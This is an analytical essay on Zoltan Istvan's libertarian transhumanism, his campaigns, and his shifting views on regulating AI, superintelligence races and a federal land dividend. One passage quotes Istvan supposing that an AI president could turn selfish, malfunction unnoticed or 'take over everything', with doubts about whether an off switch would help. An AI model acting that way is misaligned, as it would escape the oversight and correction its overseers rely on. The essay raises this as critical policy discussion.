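# Zoltan Istvan's libertarian transhumanism and his changing view of restrictions on AI

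## Istvan's politics before he joined the Libertarians, 2013–2016

Zoltan Istvan (born 1973) is an American writer and former National Geographic journalist who has repeatedly run for public office. He advocates transhumanism, the movement to radically change human bodies, minds and lifespans through science and technology, and his main goal is to end biological death. He published the novel *The Transhumanist Wager* in 2013, founded the Transhumanist Party in 2014 and ran as its candidate for US president in 2016.

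Libertarians want a state that does little beyond protecting people from force and fraud. Libertarian transhumanists think people should be free to develop and use radical technology with little or no government interference. Istvan didn't join the Libertarian Party until 2017, but during his presidential campaign Benedikter, Siepmann and McIntosh had already suggested, in *Zoltan Istvan's "Teleological Egocentric Functionalism"*, that he might count as a leading libertarian figure in the transhumanist movement. The libertarian label partly fits his novel but is a poor fit for his campaign.

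### The novel

The hero of Istvan's novel, Jethro Knights, is a philosopher determined never to die. When Christian militants and the US government nearly crush research on life extension, a Russian oil tycoon gives Knights $10 billion. He spends it on Transhumania, a floating city in international waters for some 10,000 scientists and their families. Knights pays the scientists very well and frees them from government rules. He also bans labor unions, offers no welfare and expels anyone who misses a target. When the world's navies attack, Transhumania's hackers sabotage the missile guidance so that the fleets destroy one another. Knights then takes over the planet and abolishes its nations.

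Several reviewers compared the book to the work of Ayn Rand, whose novels portray capitalists as heroes. Stolyarov, in *The Businessman as Radical Revolutionary in Zoltan Istvan's "The Transhumanist Wager"*, admired the book's portrayal of enterprise but judged Knights "more of a utilitarian than a libertarian". Knights treats markets and private property as tools, and residents keep their homes only while they adhere to his manifesto. A libertarian could perhaps defend those terms because everyone on Transhumania signed a contract, and could certainly defend shooting back at an invading navy. But Stolyarov's objection looks decisive when applied to the conquest of the world.

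Knights calls his creed Teleological Egocentric Functionalism (TEF), and Istvan also presents it as a philosophy outside the novel. Knights explains the name in a speech that Stolyarov quotes. "Teleological" means that every advanced individual has evolution as a built-in purpose and destiny. "Egocentric" means that each person's selfish desires come first. "Functional" means that only reason and consequences count, and Knights explicitly excludes fairness and altruism.

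Three laws then rank a transhumanist's duties. The first is to safeguard one's own existence above all else. The second is to strive for omnipotence as quickly as possible without violating the first, and the third is to safeguard "value in the universe" without violating the other two. The laws do not mention other people, unless they count as part of that value.

### The wager

Underneath TEF lies the argument that gives the novel its name. Istvan puts it in a few sentences, which come to this:

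1. Anyone who reasons, and who loves and values life, will want to live as long as possible, and ideally forever.
2. Nobody can know in advance whether they will be immortal once they die.
3. Doing nothing does not improve the odds, since everyone seems to die someday and may then cease to exist.
4. So the most logical course is to do something scientifically constructive about immortality before death comes.

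The name recalls Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that a prudent person bets on God because the possible gain is infinite. Istvan also starts from uncertainty about the afterlife, but he bets on science instead. His argument depends largely on the unstated premise that science can succeed in time. He asserts this separately, saying that researchers know the goal is only decades away.

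Istvan holds that ending death is also society's most urgent goal, and he expects most people and their governments to resist at first. In TEF, opposition that directly interferes with a transhumanist's pursuit of endless life is an act of aggression and "criminal manslaughter", and transhumanists must protect their goals by any means necessary. The word "aggression" matters because many libertarians accept the non-aggression principle, the rule that people may use force only against those who first use or threaten it. If blocking research is already an attack, then force against the people blocking it becomes self-defense. This is somewhat plausible for a legal ban, which police enforce, but not for a preacher who merely argues against life extension. Yet Santa Clara University's *Transhumanism Ethics and the Internet* reports that Istvan once proposed at a conference that people who speak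 out against transhumanism might be committing a crime.

Istvan considered life extension urgent because so many people were dying. In a 2015 column that Benedikter and colleagues quote, he wrote that about 150,000 people die every day, most of them from aging and disease. He thought science would almost certainly overcome mortality within 30 years. If he was right, delaying the cure by a day would mean up to 150,000 more deaths, and delaying it by a year up to 55 million, so caution would not be a neutral choice. In *All of zoltanistvan's Comments + Replies*, his collected posts on the discussion forum LessWrong, Istvan used this reasoning to defend a public warning to people who hinder life extension. He wrote that "lives are on the line" and added that the threat was his own and not the movement's.

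The argument has several gaps. Many people love life but would still give up some of it for their children or their faith, and Istvan gives no good reason to call them irrational. Benedikter and colleagues complain that he never says exactly what "reasonable" means. One person's wish not to die does not obviously create a duty for anyone else. And delaying a piece of research by a year delays the cure by a year only if the cure depends on that research, which nobody knows beforehand.

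More seriously, the four steps don't show that every technology improves the odds of survival. A gene therapy might, but an engineered plague would reduce them. Someone who puts their own existence above all else has to oppose any technology they think is more likely to kill them than save them. So the wager can support speeding up one kind of research and halting another, and a person has to look outside the wager to decide which. Benedikter and colleagues report a related worry from the neuroethicist James Giordano, who saw a contradiction between pushing radical technologies and keeping society safe when no regulation restricts them.

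### AI as a national prize

AI is the obvious hard case for the wager, and Istvan was writing about it in 2015. People who discuss advanced AI usually distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly any mental task a human can, from superintelligence, which far exceeds humans in nearly every field. Istvan mostly treated the two as the same because he expected a self-aware machine to upgrade itself within weeks or even days.

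Istvan (2015), in *A Global Arms Race to Create a Superintelligent AI is Looming*, an essay for the technology site Motherboard, acknowledged the warnings of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, and granted that nobody knew whether a superintelligence would share human morals. But he said little about the machine's own intentions and wrote at length about the wrong government giving it orders. He imagined North Korea, Iran or Russia telling it to break the codes of American intelligence agencies, hack the computers tied to nuclear warheads, or override power grids and water treatment plants in every country but its own.

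He built the essay around what he called the "AI Imperative". He wrote that experts think superintelligence is likely possible, and that with enough resources it could arrive in 10 to 20 years. He argued that if people can control it, whoever launches the first superintelligence will probably have the strongest one indefinitely, because it can undermine or control all the others. He concluded that the government in charge of it will almost certainly run the most powerful nation in the world.

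Istvan saw four ways to respond to AI. Governments could outlaw its development worldwide, as they had chemical weapons, but he thought people and companies would refuse because the benefits were too promising, and he said that stopping a technology "has never really worked". An international consortium could build it, but he took the spread of nuclear weapons as a sign that rival powers would not cooperate on something so closely tied to military survival. All nations could unite under one elected government and build it together. He liked that idea and thought it might be inevitable in the long run, but expected it to take longer than the 10 to 20 years available. The fourth option was a race between countries to build it first. He expected the American military to spend trillions of dollars on AI over the following decade, in an effort many times the size of the Manhattan Project, and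 as a candidate he said he wanted AI "to belong exclusively to America", which would share the nonmilitary benefits.

Istvan wanted government to win the race to develop advanced AI, which is nearly the opposite of a hands-off policy. His position also differed from that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then the best-known writer on AI danger. As the AI researcher Goertzel (2015) read him, Bostrom wanted governments to regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps restrict it to a small set of approved researchers.

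The weak point of the AI Imperative is its assumption that people can control a superintelligence, which Istvan made in half a sentence without arguing for it. If they cannot, the first country to launch one gains nothing and has no reason to hurry. His case against a ban is also weaker than he made it sound, because he compared AI to chemical weapons, which most governments did agree to give up, however imperfectly.

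Readers on LessWrong questioned other parts of Istvan's argument. In the discussion *Transhumanist Nationalism and AI Politics*, one asked what a malign superintelligence could do that a large and determined group of humans could not do already. That is a fair question about hacking power stations, but it does not apply to Istvan's second step, because no existing organization can permanently stop every rival from catching up.

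In a sequel published the same year, *What If One Country Achieves the Singularity First*, Istvan restated the Imperative as advice that nations should do all they can to develop AI, then began to worry about where this would lead. By "singularity" he meant the point at which a human mind vastly increases its intelligence by physically merging with technology. A government that owned the only superintelligence could reserve merging for its own citizens, the very rich or party officials, and whoever merged first would have every reason to keep others out. The merged minds might decide that Earth was not worth keeping, or might want to enslave everyone on it. Istvan admitted that he had no easy answer, but said, with a recognizably libertarian instinct, that he disliked any single entity or group having so much possible power over another. An American monopoly on superintelligence would give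 Americans that power over everyone else, and he did not say how he reconciled such a monopoly with his objection.

Istvan still did not want AI development to stop. In a campaign article from the same period, *Why I'm Running for President As the Transhumanist Candidate*, he wrote that transhumanists want, among other things, to create a superintelligence that could teach people to repair the environment. In another column, he asked whether an AI should one day be president.

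### What the 2016 platform asked of the state

Istvan knew he would not win. He appeared on no state ballot, and he estimated from social media, donations and event turnout that his party had about 25,000 followers. The campaign was a publicity effort centered on the Immortality Bus, a coffin-shaped bus that he drove across the country. In December 2015 he delivered a "Transhumanist Bill of Rights" to the US Capitol.

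Istvan's program had 20 points, several of which a libertarian could have supported. He wanted to use new technology to cut the size and cost of government, and to legalize all drugs. He proposed a flat tax until robots had taken most jobs, and then phasing out individual taxes. He also defended "morphological freedom", the right to do anything to one's own body as long as it harms no one else.

The rest of the list would have required a large state. Istvan called for free public education at every level, a dramatic expansion of space exploration with public and private money, and a "scientific and educational industrial complex" to replace the military one, with spending on cancer and heart disease instead of foreign wars. According to Benedikter and colleagues, he said elsewhere that moving 20 percent of the defense budget into longevity science would quickly bring the defeat of death closer.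 He also wanted to make college compulsory, which is hard to reconcile with any version of libertarianism. In the Religion Dispatches interview *"We Blew it" on Climate Change, But May Survive Anyway*, he said that people then under twenty would probably live to 150 and should therefore spend longer in school.

Istvan also supported universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without a work requirement. He expected robots and software to take most jobs within 30 years. In a February 2015 column that Benedikter and colleagues quote, he argued that without some form of redistribution, mass revolutions would follow, and that the rich would rather give up some of their money than rule over a ruined society. He hoped that a basic income could replace welfare, Social Security and dozens of other programs without enlarging the government, and it might well have needed fewer officials.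 But it still needed funding, and he was also promising to phase out individual taxes. He later proposed, as a Libertarian, to fund a basic income by leasing out federal land, under a plan called the Federal Land Dividend.

The platform addresses dangerous technology only briefly. Its third point calls for stronger government awareness and policies to protect against existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and lists AI alongside plagues, asteroids, climate change and nuclear war. The Bill of Rights likewise calls for "every reasonable precaution" against rogue AI. Neither text names an agency, a license or a test that an AI developer would have to pass. The Bill of Rights is blunter about the danger of too little science. Its second article would forbid, under penalty of law, any cultural, ethnic or religious perspective that influences government policy from impeding life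 extension, which restates the novel's manslaughter charge in legal language.

It is hard to tell how much of this Istvan believed. He distanced his campaign from TEF, and Benedikter and colleagues noticed that he was now proposing a basic income after writing fiction in which welfare was abolished. He later said that the platform had not always matched his personal views. He even wrote a column at the time titled *Eliminating Money, Taxes, and Ownership Will Bring Forth Technoutopia*, about a visit to the futurist Jacque Fresco.

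He had meanwhile interviewed to be the running mate of Gary Johnson, the Libertarian candidate for president, and had stayed overnight at Johnson's house in New Mexico. In Engadget's *What the Transhumanist candidate learned from the election* (2016), he called himself a "left-leaning Libertarian", as much on the Democratic side as the Libertarian. He said he would probably run as a Libertarian next time, though most Libertarians would say he was not libertarian enough.

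## The case for leaving technology unregulated, 2017–2019

Istvan joined the Libertarian Party within months of the 2016 election, and over the next three years he sought one office and three nominations. On February 12, 2017, he announced in Newsweek that he would run for governor of California as a Libertarian. His reasons were partly practical. In an email quoted in Engadget's *Transhumanist politician wants to run for governor of California*, he said he had learned that a campaign needs managers, volunteers and supporters, and the Libertarians already had tens of thousands of active supporters in the state.

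The party was lukewarm about him. At its state convention in late April 2018, delegates endorsed both Libertarian candidates, Istvan and Nickolas Wildstar, in a single motion, but opponents of the double endorsement then forced separate votes. According to the Libertarian Party of Santa Clara County's *From the Front Lines*, Wildstar spoke for ten minutes and won his endorsement without objection, while Istvan, who had already left, won his by 45 votes to 35. In the June 5 primary, where candidates of all parties compete and the top two advance, Istvan came fifteenth of 27 with 14,462 votes (0.2 percent). A lower figure in circulation, 8,576, comes from an incomplete count.

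In November or December 2017, while still running for governor, Istvan began talking about seeking the 2020 Libertarian presidential nomination. Accounts differ on whether he announced a run or was only considering one, though Ballot Access News, a site that covers election law and small parties, later listed him among the declared candidates. He reportedly withdrew in January 2019; the date comes from one of his own blog posts. That November he entered the Republican primaries against Donald Trump and got onto the ballot in several states, including California and Texas, as Communications of the ACM reported. He left that race on March 19, 2020. On April 9 he announced on Facebook that he wanted to be the Libertarian candidate for vice president, but the party chose Spike Cohen.

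### "Undisturbed and unregulated"

Istvan made his best-known statement on regulation in the summer of 2017, during the governor's race. In *The Growing World of Libertarian Transhumanism*, published in The American Conservative, he wrote that a top priority for transhumanists is freedom from the government, so that radical experiments and research can go on "undisturbed and unregulated".

Istvan hardly defends the demand. Much of the essay describes how quickly transhumanism is spreading and how nearly stepping on a landmine in Vietnam made him decide to devote his life to overcoming death. The technologies he lists are bionic arms, brain implants, ectogenesis (growing a fetus outside the body), artificial intelligence, exoskeleton suits, designer babies and gene editing. He doesn't discuss AI separately, or consider whether a device worn by one person should fall under the same policy as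 a technology that could affect everybody.

Two of his examples of progress came from governments. The British Parliament had approved a procedure for creating babies with genetic material from three people, and President Obama had given $70 million to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop brain chips. Istvan apparently accepted public money for radical science as long as the government did not then interfere. Stricter libertarians would object to such funding because it comes from taxes. In an interview that year with the technology site New Atlas, Istvan said that transhumanists need politics because so much research money comes from the government, and because the law decides whether someone who gets a brain implant goes to jail.

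In the Newsweek announcement, Istvan called for leaders with the courage to pursue bioengineering for the environment and a vaccine or gene-editing cure for cancer. He told Engadget that "we should bet the farm" on a list of technologies that began with artificial intelligence, which he said was how to grow an economy. According to Big Think's *Could This Transhumanist Be the next Governor of California?*, he also opposed federal regulations that could hamper AI and gene editing, although a governor could have done little about them.

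The one clear exception is in *Becoming Transhuman*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute's online journal Cato Unbound (Istvan, 2018). Istvan rejected stopping the progress of science in any way "unless it is explicitly harming people", but he agreed that America needed task forces and even national bodies to consider robot rights and eventually put them into effect. Such rights would limit what owners could do with their robots, so he did not oppose every new law about AI, though he did oppose laws that would stop people from building it.

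### The argument from rights

Istvan had two arguments for this policy and rarely separated them. He gave the first most clearly in August 2017, when Erich Prince of the online magazine Merion West asked him how transhumanism and libertarianism were connected. Istvan answered that both movements believe in morphological freedom, which ends only where it would "hurt someone else". He said that your body belongs to you and called this part of the non-aggression principle. When he shared the New Atlas interview online, Istvan added that the libertarian protection of private property can also apply to the human body.

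Put in order, the argument goes like this:

1. Each person owns their own body. Philosophers call this self-ownership.
2. Owners may do what they like with their property as long as they do not use force against anyone else.
3. Someone who gets a robotic arm or a gene therapy uses no force against anyone.
4. A law against the procedure threatens that person with fines or prison, so the state is the first to use force.
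5. The law therefore violates the non-aggression principle.

For a competent adult, the conclusion follows if the first two steps are true. Many people reject the first, that people own their bodies outright. Istvan complained in *Becoming Transhuman* that most American leaders see the body as a God-given temple that only God may alter. Someone who believes this has no reason to accept the first step, and Istvan offers them no argument for it.

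Even if accepted, the argument covers much less than his list of technologies. Parents who design a baby alter someone else's body, and most research does not involve the scientist's own body. Istvan's answer to Prince began with what people may do to themselves and ended with government "staying out of the way of people wanting to do science". A libertarian can still defend a private laboratory because its owners paid for the equipment and its staff agreed to work there. But that defense does not permit hurting others either, and a laboratory can hurt far more people than a man with a robotic arm can.

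In a 2017 interview that Big Think quotes, Istvan also said that everyone has a "universal right to indefinite lifespans", which does not obviously fit the argument against regulation. If he meant that nobody may stop a person from seeking treatment for aging, self-ownership is enough to support the claim. If he meant that everyone is entitled to receive the treatment, a libertarian would ask who has to pay for it.

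### The argument from results

Istvan's second argument, which he had made before, is that more people die the longer a cure for aging is delayed. This argument does not depend on private property. In the American Conservative essay he added the role of government, writing that human death might end by mid-century "if governments allow the science and medicine to develop". On this view, a government that slows the research is responsible for the people who die in the meantime.

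Istvan looked to history for evidence that governments and churches slow technology down. In *Deniers and Critics of AI Will Only Be Left Behind*, his second essay for Cato Unbound, he wrote that anesthesia, vaccines and stem cells all had to overcome pressure from conservatives and Christians. He believed that if formal religion had not held the country back for 250 years, Americans would already be living in the transhumanist future instead of arguing about it. His current example was CRISPR, a powerful new gene-editing method. In 2015 some people had called for a moratorium on its use. Istvan wanted "unhindered research" and warned that China would not wait for American believers to make up their minds.

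Istvan called for no regulation, but his historical examples support a narrower conclusion because they are about religious opposition. A rule that a company must test a drug on animals before giving it to people has nothing to do with Christianity. Such rules also save lives. The United States escaped most of the birth defects that thalidomide caused in Europe because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it. An estimate of the harm regulation does has to subtract the harm it prevents, and Istvan never attempted such an estimate.

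UnHerd, a British opinion site, raised a different objection to the American Conservative essay. It argued that people won't become immortal soon because overcoming death is too difficult, and that red tape has little to do with it. This seems mostly right. If rules were the main obstacle, some country with loose rules would presumably have got much further by now. But regulation could be a minor cause of delay and still lead to a great many deaths, given how many people die of aging.

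The two arguments can also conflict. If people own their bodies, the state has no right to ban a dangerous implant, even when the ban would save lives, or to tax anyone to fund longevity research. It may do both if what matters is the number of lives saved. Istvan argued from self-ownership when he wanted government to leave people alone and from lives saved when he wanted it to spend money on science. His libertarian critics noticed this inconsistency but described it in different terms.

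### Was he a libertarian?

When Ballot Access News reported that Istvan was running for governor, one reader commented that he had heard Istvan held "quite a few views that are not compatible with libertarianism", and that if so the Libertarian Party should not nominate him. Another welcomed him because a bit of heresy would make people think. Istvan replied in the thread that he was a member of both the state and national parties and had been in close touch with both before deciding to run. He accepted that some of his past ideas had seemed incompatible with libertarianism, but said that in 2016 he had been representing the transhumanist movement and not always his own beliefs, and that this time he would represent his "libertarian values".

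*Why Zoltan Istvan Isn't a True Libertarian* (2017), published in May on the site The Rouser, argued that Istvan's scientific ideals seemed to promote some other worldview, and that transhumanists avoid the ethical problems of a civilization that people can hack. Istvan shared the article on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, commenting that it contained "some mangled facts" but was still worth reading.

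A week after the American Conservative essay, the same magazine published a more serious attack by Kai Weiss, an international relations student who worked for two libertarian think tanks in Vienna. In *Transhumanism Is Not Libertarian, It’s an Abomination*, Weiss objected that Istvan never asks whether people should want telepathy headsets or designer babies. He thought Istvan had confused the libertarian rule that people may do what they like if nobody gets hurt with the idea that they should do whatever they can.

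Weiss also compared transhumanists to socialists. Leon Trotsky had predicted that under communism the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle or Goethe, and Weiss thought Istvan shared this dream of perfect human beings. He cited another libertarian, Jeff Deist, who had written that liberty does not require a "new man". The comparison is weak as it stands, because Soviet leaders tried to remake people by force, while Istvan mostly wanted people to be allowed to remake themselves.

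But Weiss had found a case where Istvan did want the state involved. If people stop dying and keep having children, the world may become overpopulated. In an earlier article, Istvan had responded to this problem by writing, "I cautiously endorse the idea of licensing parents". Couples would have to pass tests, much like a driving test, before having a child. Weiss thought this showed that Istvan drops his libertarianism whenever it conflicts with his transhumanism. It also undermines Istvan's answer to the party's doubters. He could attribute compulsory college to a platform he wrote on behalf of a movement, but he had endorsed licensing parents in his own name.

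Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason and a recent fellow panelist of Istvan's, replied to Weiss there in *Transhumanism and Libertarianism Are Entirely Compatible*. He agreed that Istvan puts little effort into connecting transhumanism with libertarian thought, and that licensing parents is authoritarian. But he pointed out that Weiss never says what is wrong with the technologies he lists. Bailey wrote that libertarians do care about what people should want, but that the question is who has the right to stop people from pursuing "private and non-aggressive desires" they have thought over.

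Bailey supported this by citing the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that freedom matters most where people know least, because nobody can predict which experiments will turn out well. On this view, people make progress by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so forbidding experiments in advance would be foolish.

Weiss and Bailey hardly disagreed about the law by this point. Weiss had already conceded that "the state shouldn't prohibit it", with a possible exception for parents who give their baby a pig's nose. He was arguing that libertarians should disapprove of transhumanism, and Bailey was arguing that they should permit it, and a person can consistently do both. If libertarianism is a view about when people may use force, Bailey was right that it is compatible with transhumanism. That doesn't make everything Istvan proposed libertarian, and neither Weiss nor Bailey thought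 it did.

### An implant and an experiment

Bailey's defense depends on the word "non-aggressive", just as Istvan's depends on the condition that nobody else gets hurt. Neither explained how this applies to an act that will probably hurt nobody but might hurt a lot of people. Comparing two cases helps show how far the argument from rights extends. This test relies on the philosopher Robert Nozick's discussion of risky acts in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), probably the most influential philosophical defense of a minimal state, and is not Istvan's own.

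An implant is the easy case for leaving technology unregulated. Istvan has a chip in his hand that opens his front door. If the wound gets infected, he is the one harmed, and he accepted that risk. A burglar who copied the signal would get into Istvan's house. If the manufacturer lied about the chip, Istvan could sue for fraud. A libertarian has no reason to let the state forbid such an implant, and many non-libertarians would agree.

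Suppose a company wants to run an AI experiment with a one-in-a-million chance (an invented number) of killing everyone on Earth. The company owns its computers, and its engineers are all volunteers. The experiment will almost certainly hurt no one, but most of the risk falls on strangers who never agreed to it, and self-ownership protects their bodies as much as the engineers'.

Nozick asked how unlikely a harm must be before imposing the risk of it on someone no longer violates their rights. He rejected the view that any chance of harm violates rights, since it would rule out driving and most of ordinary life. One alternative is to multiply the probability of the harm by its size and say that an act violates a person's rights when the result passes a fixed threshold. Worse harms would then be forbidden at lower probabilities. But Nozick noticed that this fits poorly with the libertarian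 view that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, however little the owner misses it. If there is no minimum size for a certain harm, it is hard to justify a minimum for an uncertain one.

The AI case adds another difficulty for a theory based only on each individual's burden. A one-in-a-million chance of death is about the risk of a 250-mile drive, which might well fall under the threshold for each stranger. But across the roughly 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, that risk amounts to about 7,600 expected deaths, a total that the theory leaves out.

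Another option is to let people impose risks on others as long as they compensate anyone they injure. Nozick objected that people would still live in fear of some acts, and nobody would compensate those who were frightened but not injured. The objection is even stronger here, because if the experiment goes wrong, nobody will be left to pay or receive compensation.

Nozick concluded that people may sometimes forbid an act because it is too risky, but that they may then owe something to the person they stop. His example was someone with epilepsy who is not allowed to drive. Because driving is a normal part of life, the people made safer by the ban should compensate that person for the disadvantage. He did not want the principle to cover a person who plays Russian roulette on others without their consent, or a manufacturer with an unusually dangerous process. The AI company looks a lot like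 that manufacturer, so a libertarian who follows Nozick could stop its experiment without owing it anything if the risk is high enough, though Nozick did not say how high that is.

Hayek's argument doesn't help the company much either, because trial and error works only when people survive the errors and others can learn from them. That is possible with a bad implant, which can be removed, but not with an experiment that kills everyone.

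The argument from results could still favor going ahead, depending on how much waiting would reduce the risk from AI. By Istvan's count, delaying a cure for death by a year would lead to up to 55 million deaths, about 0.7 percent of the people then alive. Even if waiting a year delayed the cure by a full year, it would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. If it lowered the chance by less, Istvan would have a case for hurrying. This comparison counts only people already alive, and including future generations would make the case for waiting much stronger.

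Istvan partly recognized that AI was different. In the same summer as the American Conservative essay, he told Prince that AI would not be smart enough to need regulation for another ten years. But once it was almost as smart as humans, someone would "have to step in" and ask whether people really wanted such a species on the planet, and he thought the answer was probably no. He was thus prepared to restrict research that had not yet hurt anybody, which went beyond his exception for science that is "explicitly harming people". He didn't say who would step in, though it is hard to think of anyone but a government who could.

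## How AI fitted into his campaigns, 2017–2020

About three weeks before Istvan told Prince that AI would need no regulation for another ten years, Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that it called for swift and decisive government intervention, according to *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017). KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, quoted his reason: "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late". Istvan, who was running for governor, shared Musk's worry about the dangers of AI. He told Prince that he had consulted for the US Navy, and that a machine as smart as humans that wanted to "do a Terminator trick" would be a global security issue at the highest level.

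Istvan proposed no immediate limits on AI research in his campaign interviews, essays or platforms from 2017 to 2020. The closest he came was saying that someone would have to step in once AI was almost as smart as humans. The top issues in his race for governor were a basic income, drug decriminalization and lower taxes, not AI. He thought people could live with advanced AI if they merged with it, America got it before China, and those who lost their jobs received a basic income.

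### Merging with machines

Istvan's main safeguard was the "neurolace", a brain implant that would connect a person's thoughts directly to a computer. He told Prince that AI could become much smarter than people as long as they could tap into it, because "then we're one and the same with AI". In his 2018 essay *Becoming Transhuman*, he predicted that mega-corporations and very rich individuals would probably own the new technology, and that the masses could survive and thrive only by merging with it. He advised people to "go full cyborg". In early 2020 he still said that people would need robotic limbs, and headsets or brain implants, to keep up with machines.

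Connecting people's brains to AI mostly addresses the danger of their being left behind. A journalist with an implant might still compete with software that writes articles. It doesn't address the danger of an AI whose goals differ from people's, because connecting two minds does not give them the same goals. A person who connects to a hostile AI gives it access to their brain. Istvan would presumably reply that there would no longer be a separate AI to be hostile, but he also told Prince that people could then "allow AI to lead us". If the AI leads and is far smarter, it is unclear what the human half contributes.

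Merging also protects people only if the implants arrive before the superintelligence. Istvan saw this, and told Prince that the real question was how fast people could develop them. Yet in *Becoming Transhuman* he expected a machine with human intelligence to become many times smarter within a year, and thought laws written for it would already be nearly obsolete. Whoever was supposed to step in would therefore have about a year. His own reasoning seems to call for slowing AI down until the implants are ready. He didn't make that a condition in these campaigns, but by 2026 he did, as he told Shapira in *The Only Politician Thinking Clearly About Superintelligence*.

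### An AI president

Istvan had already proposed letting an AI serve as president. During his 2016 campaign, he challenged Watson, the IBM computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to a debate after its admirers set up a presidential campaign page for it. IBM declined. Istvan told Newsweek that human leaders are "selfish mammals", while an AI president could be "truly altruistic" and immune to lobbyists. He thought robots might be suitable for the office by 2028. According to an article that the Lifeboat Foundation shared around the time of the governor's race, he acknowledged that the idea would require amending the Constitution.

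In an Esquire interview, excerpted in Afflictor's *I Have Advocated For The Use Of Artificial Intelligence*, Istvan said that hackers could get into an AI president, that it could turn selfish, or that it could malfunction without anybody noticing. Because it would be connected to all other machines, it could also "just take over everything". He then suggested imagining an on-and-off switch. But a switch helps only if someone notices the malfunction and can still reach the switch, and he had just given reasons to doubt both.

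The proposal suggests that Istvan distrusted human motives more than he distrusted machines. He traced bad government to animal selfishness and hoped that programmers could leave it out, much as he had assumed in his 2015 arms race essay that AI could be controlled. Libertarians would also object that a president's powers should be limited, however kind the president is. Istvan's machine would serve "the greater good" of the whole country, and that goal doesn't obviously require respecting self-ownership when violating it would help more people.

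### Getting there before China

In his 2020 platform, Istvan promised to beat China in the AI race. According to The Washington Times (2019), he worried that China would surpass the United States in AI, gene editing and neural prosthetics. He told Sullivan (2019), in *GOP candidate pitches robots and immortality to Iowa voters*, that Americans might "wake up in four or eight years" to find China the dominant player in the world. In his second Cato essay, he was also thankful that China and Russia were "forcing the issue", because he believed that American governments cut red tape when necessary to remain the strongest nation.

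Like the race he had backed in 2015, this one could protect Americans from a rival government but not from an AI that nobody can control. Racing probably makes such an AI more likely, because it leaves less time for checking the work. It also undermines the one restriction Istvan had contemplated. If Washington decided in 2027, ten years after he spoke to Prince, that AI was getting too smart and stepped in, China could carry on. Istvan had made the same objection to a moratorium on gene editing, but he never explained why it applied to CRISPR and not to AI.

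An AI race need not require a large state, since a government could remove rules and let companies compete. Istvan leaned toward this approach in Mediaite's *Meet the Microchipped Transhumanist ‘Cyborg’ Who's Running Against Trump*, where he said that innovation requires free markets and that Europe had created hardly anything innovative in fifty years. In 2015, by contrast, he had expected trillions in military spending on AI.

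Other parts of the 2020 platform were much less hands-off. Sullivan reports that Istvan would have radically expanded police use of facial recognition and tracking devices, and that he wanted to "rollback privacy norms that inhibit technology". Surveillance of this kind is a large part of what Americans fear from Chinese AI, so a libertarian might reasonably ask what the United States would gain by winning an AI race with China if it adopted similar surveillance at home.

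### The Federal Land Dividend

Istvan expected automation to hurt people sooner than superintelligence would. In a June 2018 interview with the journalist Jakub Dymek, he predicted that millions of Americans would lose their jobs to automation by the 2020 election, and that it would replace 20 to 30 million jobs by 2025. The first forecast was wrong, or at least early, since unemployment was near a fifty-year low at the end of 2019. He also had an unusually specific plan for dealing with job losses on the scale he predicted.

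The plan began in California, where the federal government owns about 45 million acres. Istvan wanted companies to lease and develop this land, and the rent to fund a basic income for every household. In Basic Income News' *California gubernatorial candidate proposes state-wide basic income* (2017), he said the land would be "leased, not sold", leaseholders would have to return it in the same condition or better, and he would leave the national parks alone. He promised each household over $50,000 a year with no rise in taxes, and he expected the welfare system to "naturally go away".

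He told Kaye, in *California Gov Candidate*, that he valued the land at $15 trillion and assumed companies would lease 75 percent of it, which would pay each household about $57,500 a year. California had roughly 13 million households, so the total comes to about $750 billion a year, around a quarter of the state's economic output at the time. Leaseholders would have to pay about $22,000 a year for each acre, including the many acres that are desert.

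When Kaye raised the problem of remote land, Istvan answered that the most valuable land was on the coast, and put its worth at $500 billion to $1 trillion. That is at most 7 percent of his $15 trillion figure, and at the same rate of return it would pay each household only about $2,600 to $5,100 a year. He admitted to Kaye that his numbers were "pretty optimistic" and that prices would plummet if all the land came to market at once, so he proposed starting with 10 percent. A governor couldn't have done even that alone, because Congress controls transfers of federal land to the states, as a Utah law professor told Fortune (2016).

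Istvan soon extended the plan to the whole country. In a March 2018 speech, according to Basic Income News, he estimated that developing empty federal land could generate $150 trillion, about $500,000 for each American, or roughly $1,700 a month for life. At that rate, $500,000 would run out in under 25 years, so the payments could last for life only if the land brought in annual rent of about 4 percent of its supposed value.

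Istvan later published a more modest version in Newsweek. The Lifeboat Foundation's *It's Time to Consider the Federal Land Dividend* reprints part of it. He wrote that leasing 60 percent of the unused federal land could pay every American $1,000 a month for decades, if not centuries. For 333 million people, that would cost $4 trillion a year, about what the federal government spent in 2018. Using his figure of 640 million acres, leasing 60 percent of the land would have to bring in about $10,400 per acre per year.

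His acreage is roughly right. *Federal Land Leasing Energy and Local Public Finances* (2024) puts federal land at nearly 615 million acres, or 27 percent of the country. But leasing as much as he wanted would have been difficult. The Bureau of Land Management has only about 220 million unprotected acres, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Freedom Cities’ Push on Public Land Gains Viability Under Trump*, so he would also have needed a lot of national forest or protected land.

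The plan fails because Istvan's estimate of the land's value is too high. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that would like to see much of the land sold, cites a government estimate of $1.8 trillion for 2009, but considers it outdated and suggests several trillion. Istvan wasn't alone in his estimate, though. Hot Air's *Wasted Land* (2025) reports that President Trump's Interior Secretary thought federal land might be worth as much as $200 trillion.

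Market prices support the same conclusion. *Millions of Acres of Public Land Sales Slated for Tax Bill* (Natter, 2025) describes a plan to sell up to 3 million acres for perhaps $10 billion, or about $3,300 an acre. At that price, all 640 million acres would sell for around $2.1 trillion, and Istvan's tenants would pay three times the land's purchase price in rent each year. At the return he assumed, his $1,000 a month would fall to $12 if the land is worth $1.8 trillion, or to $33 if it is worth $5 trillion.

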